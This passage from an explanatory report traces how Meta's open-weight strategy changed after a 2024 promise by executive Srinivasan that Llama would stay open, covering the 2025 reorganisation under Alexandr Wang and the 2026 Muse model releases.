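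In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. By August, Wang had dissolved AGI Foundations and divided Meta's AI staff into four teams. He took charge of the language models himself at one of them, TBD Lab, and Al-Dahle and Frenkel moved to other projects under him, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence*. Srinivasan probably no longer had the job he had described, because the group responsible for Llama no longer existed.

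### Did Llama stay open?

In 2024, Srinivasan said that "Llama is going to stay open" and called this Meta's long-term strategy. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, but did not publish its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that some Muse models would be open.

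Meta kept that promise four months later with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). This standard open-source licence does not limit how many users a company can have, so in this respect Glimmer is more open than Llama 2 was. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the change of course partly to businesses wanting control over their models, which was one of Srinivasan's main arguments for Llama.

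In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama of 2024, but uses only 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had already been selling access to version 1.3 for six weeks, according to Wheatley's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Meta also kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

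Srinivasan was right in the literal sense. Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site in 2026, and it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. But he had also said that developers needed an "enduring commitment" before they spent their evenings building on a model. Meta released no new Llama after Llama 4, and it now sells its newer models while giving away older or smaller ones. Muse Spark Open is too capable to be a token offering, but Meta's current approach falls short of the full commitment he described.

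### His latest known post

It is not clear whether Srinivasan had any part in Muse. Neither Axios nor Outlook Business mentioned him in reporting the reorganisations. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) listed Cox, Paluri and the research scientist Angela Fan, but not Srinivasan, as keynote speakers at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers, in April 2025. This does not show that he had left, since news reports and keynotes feature only a few of a company's vice presidents.

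The latest dated source that places him at Meta is the TED interview of 15 October 2024. The Org describes him in the present tense as Vice President of Product, but the entry is undated and may be old.
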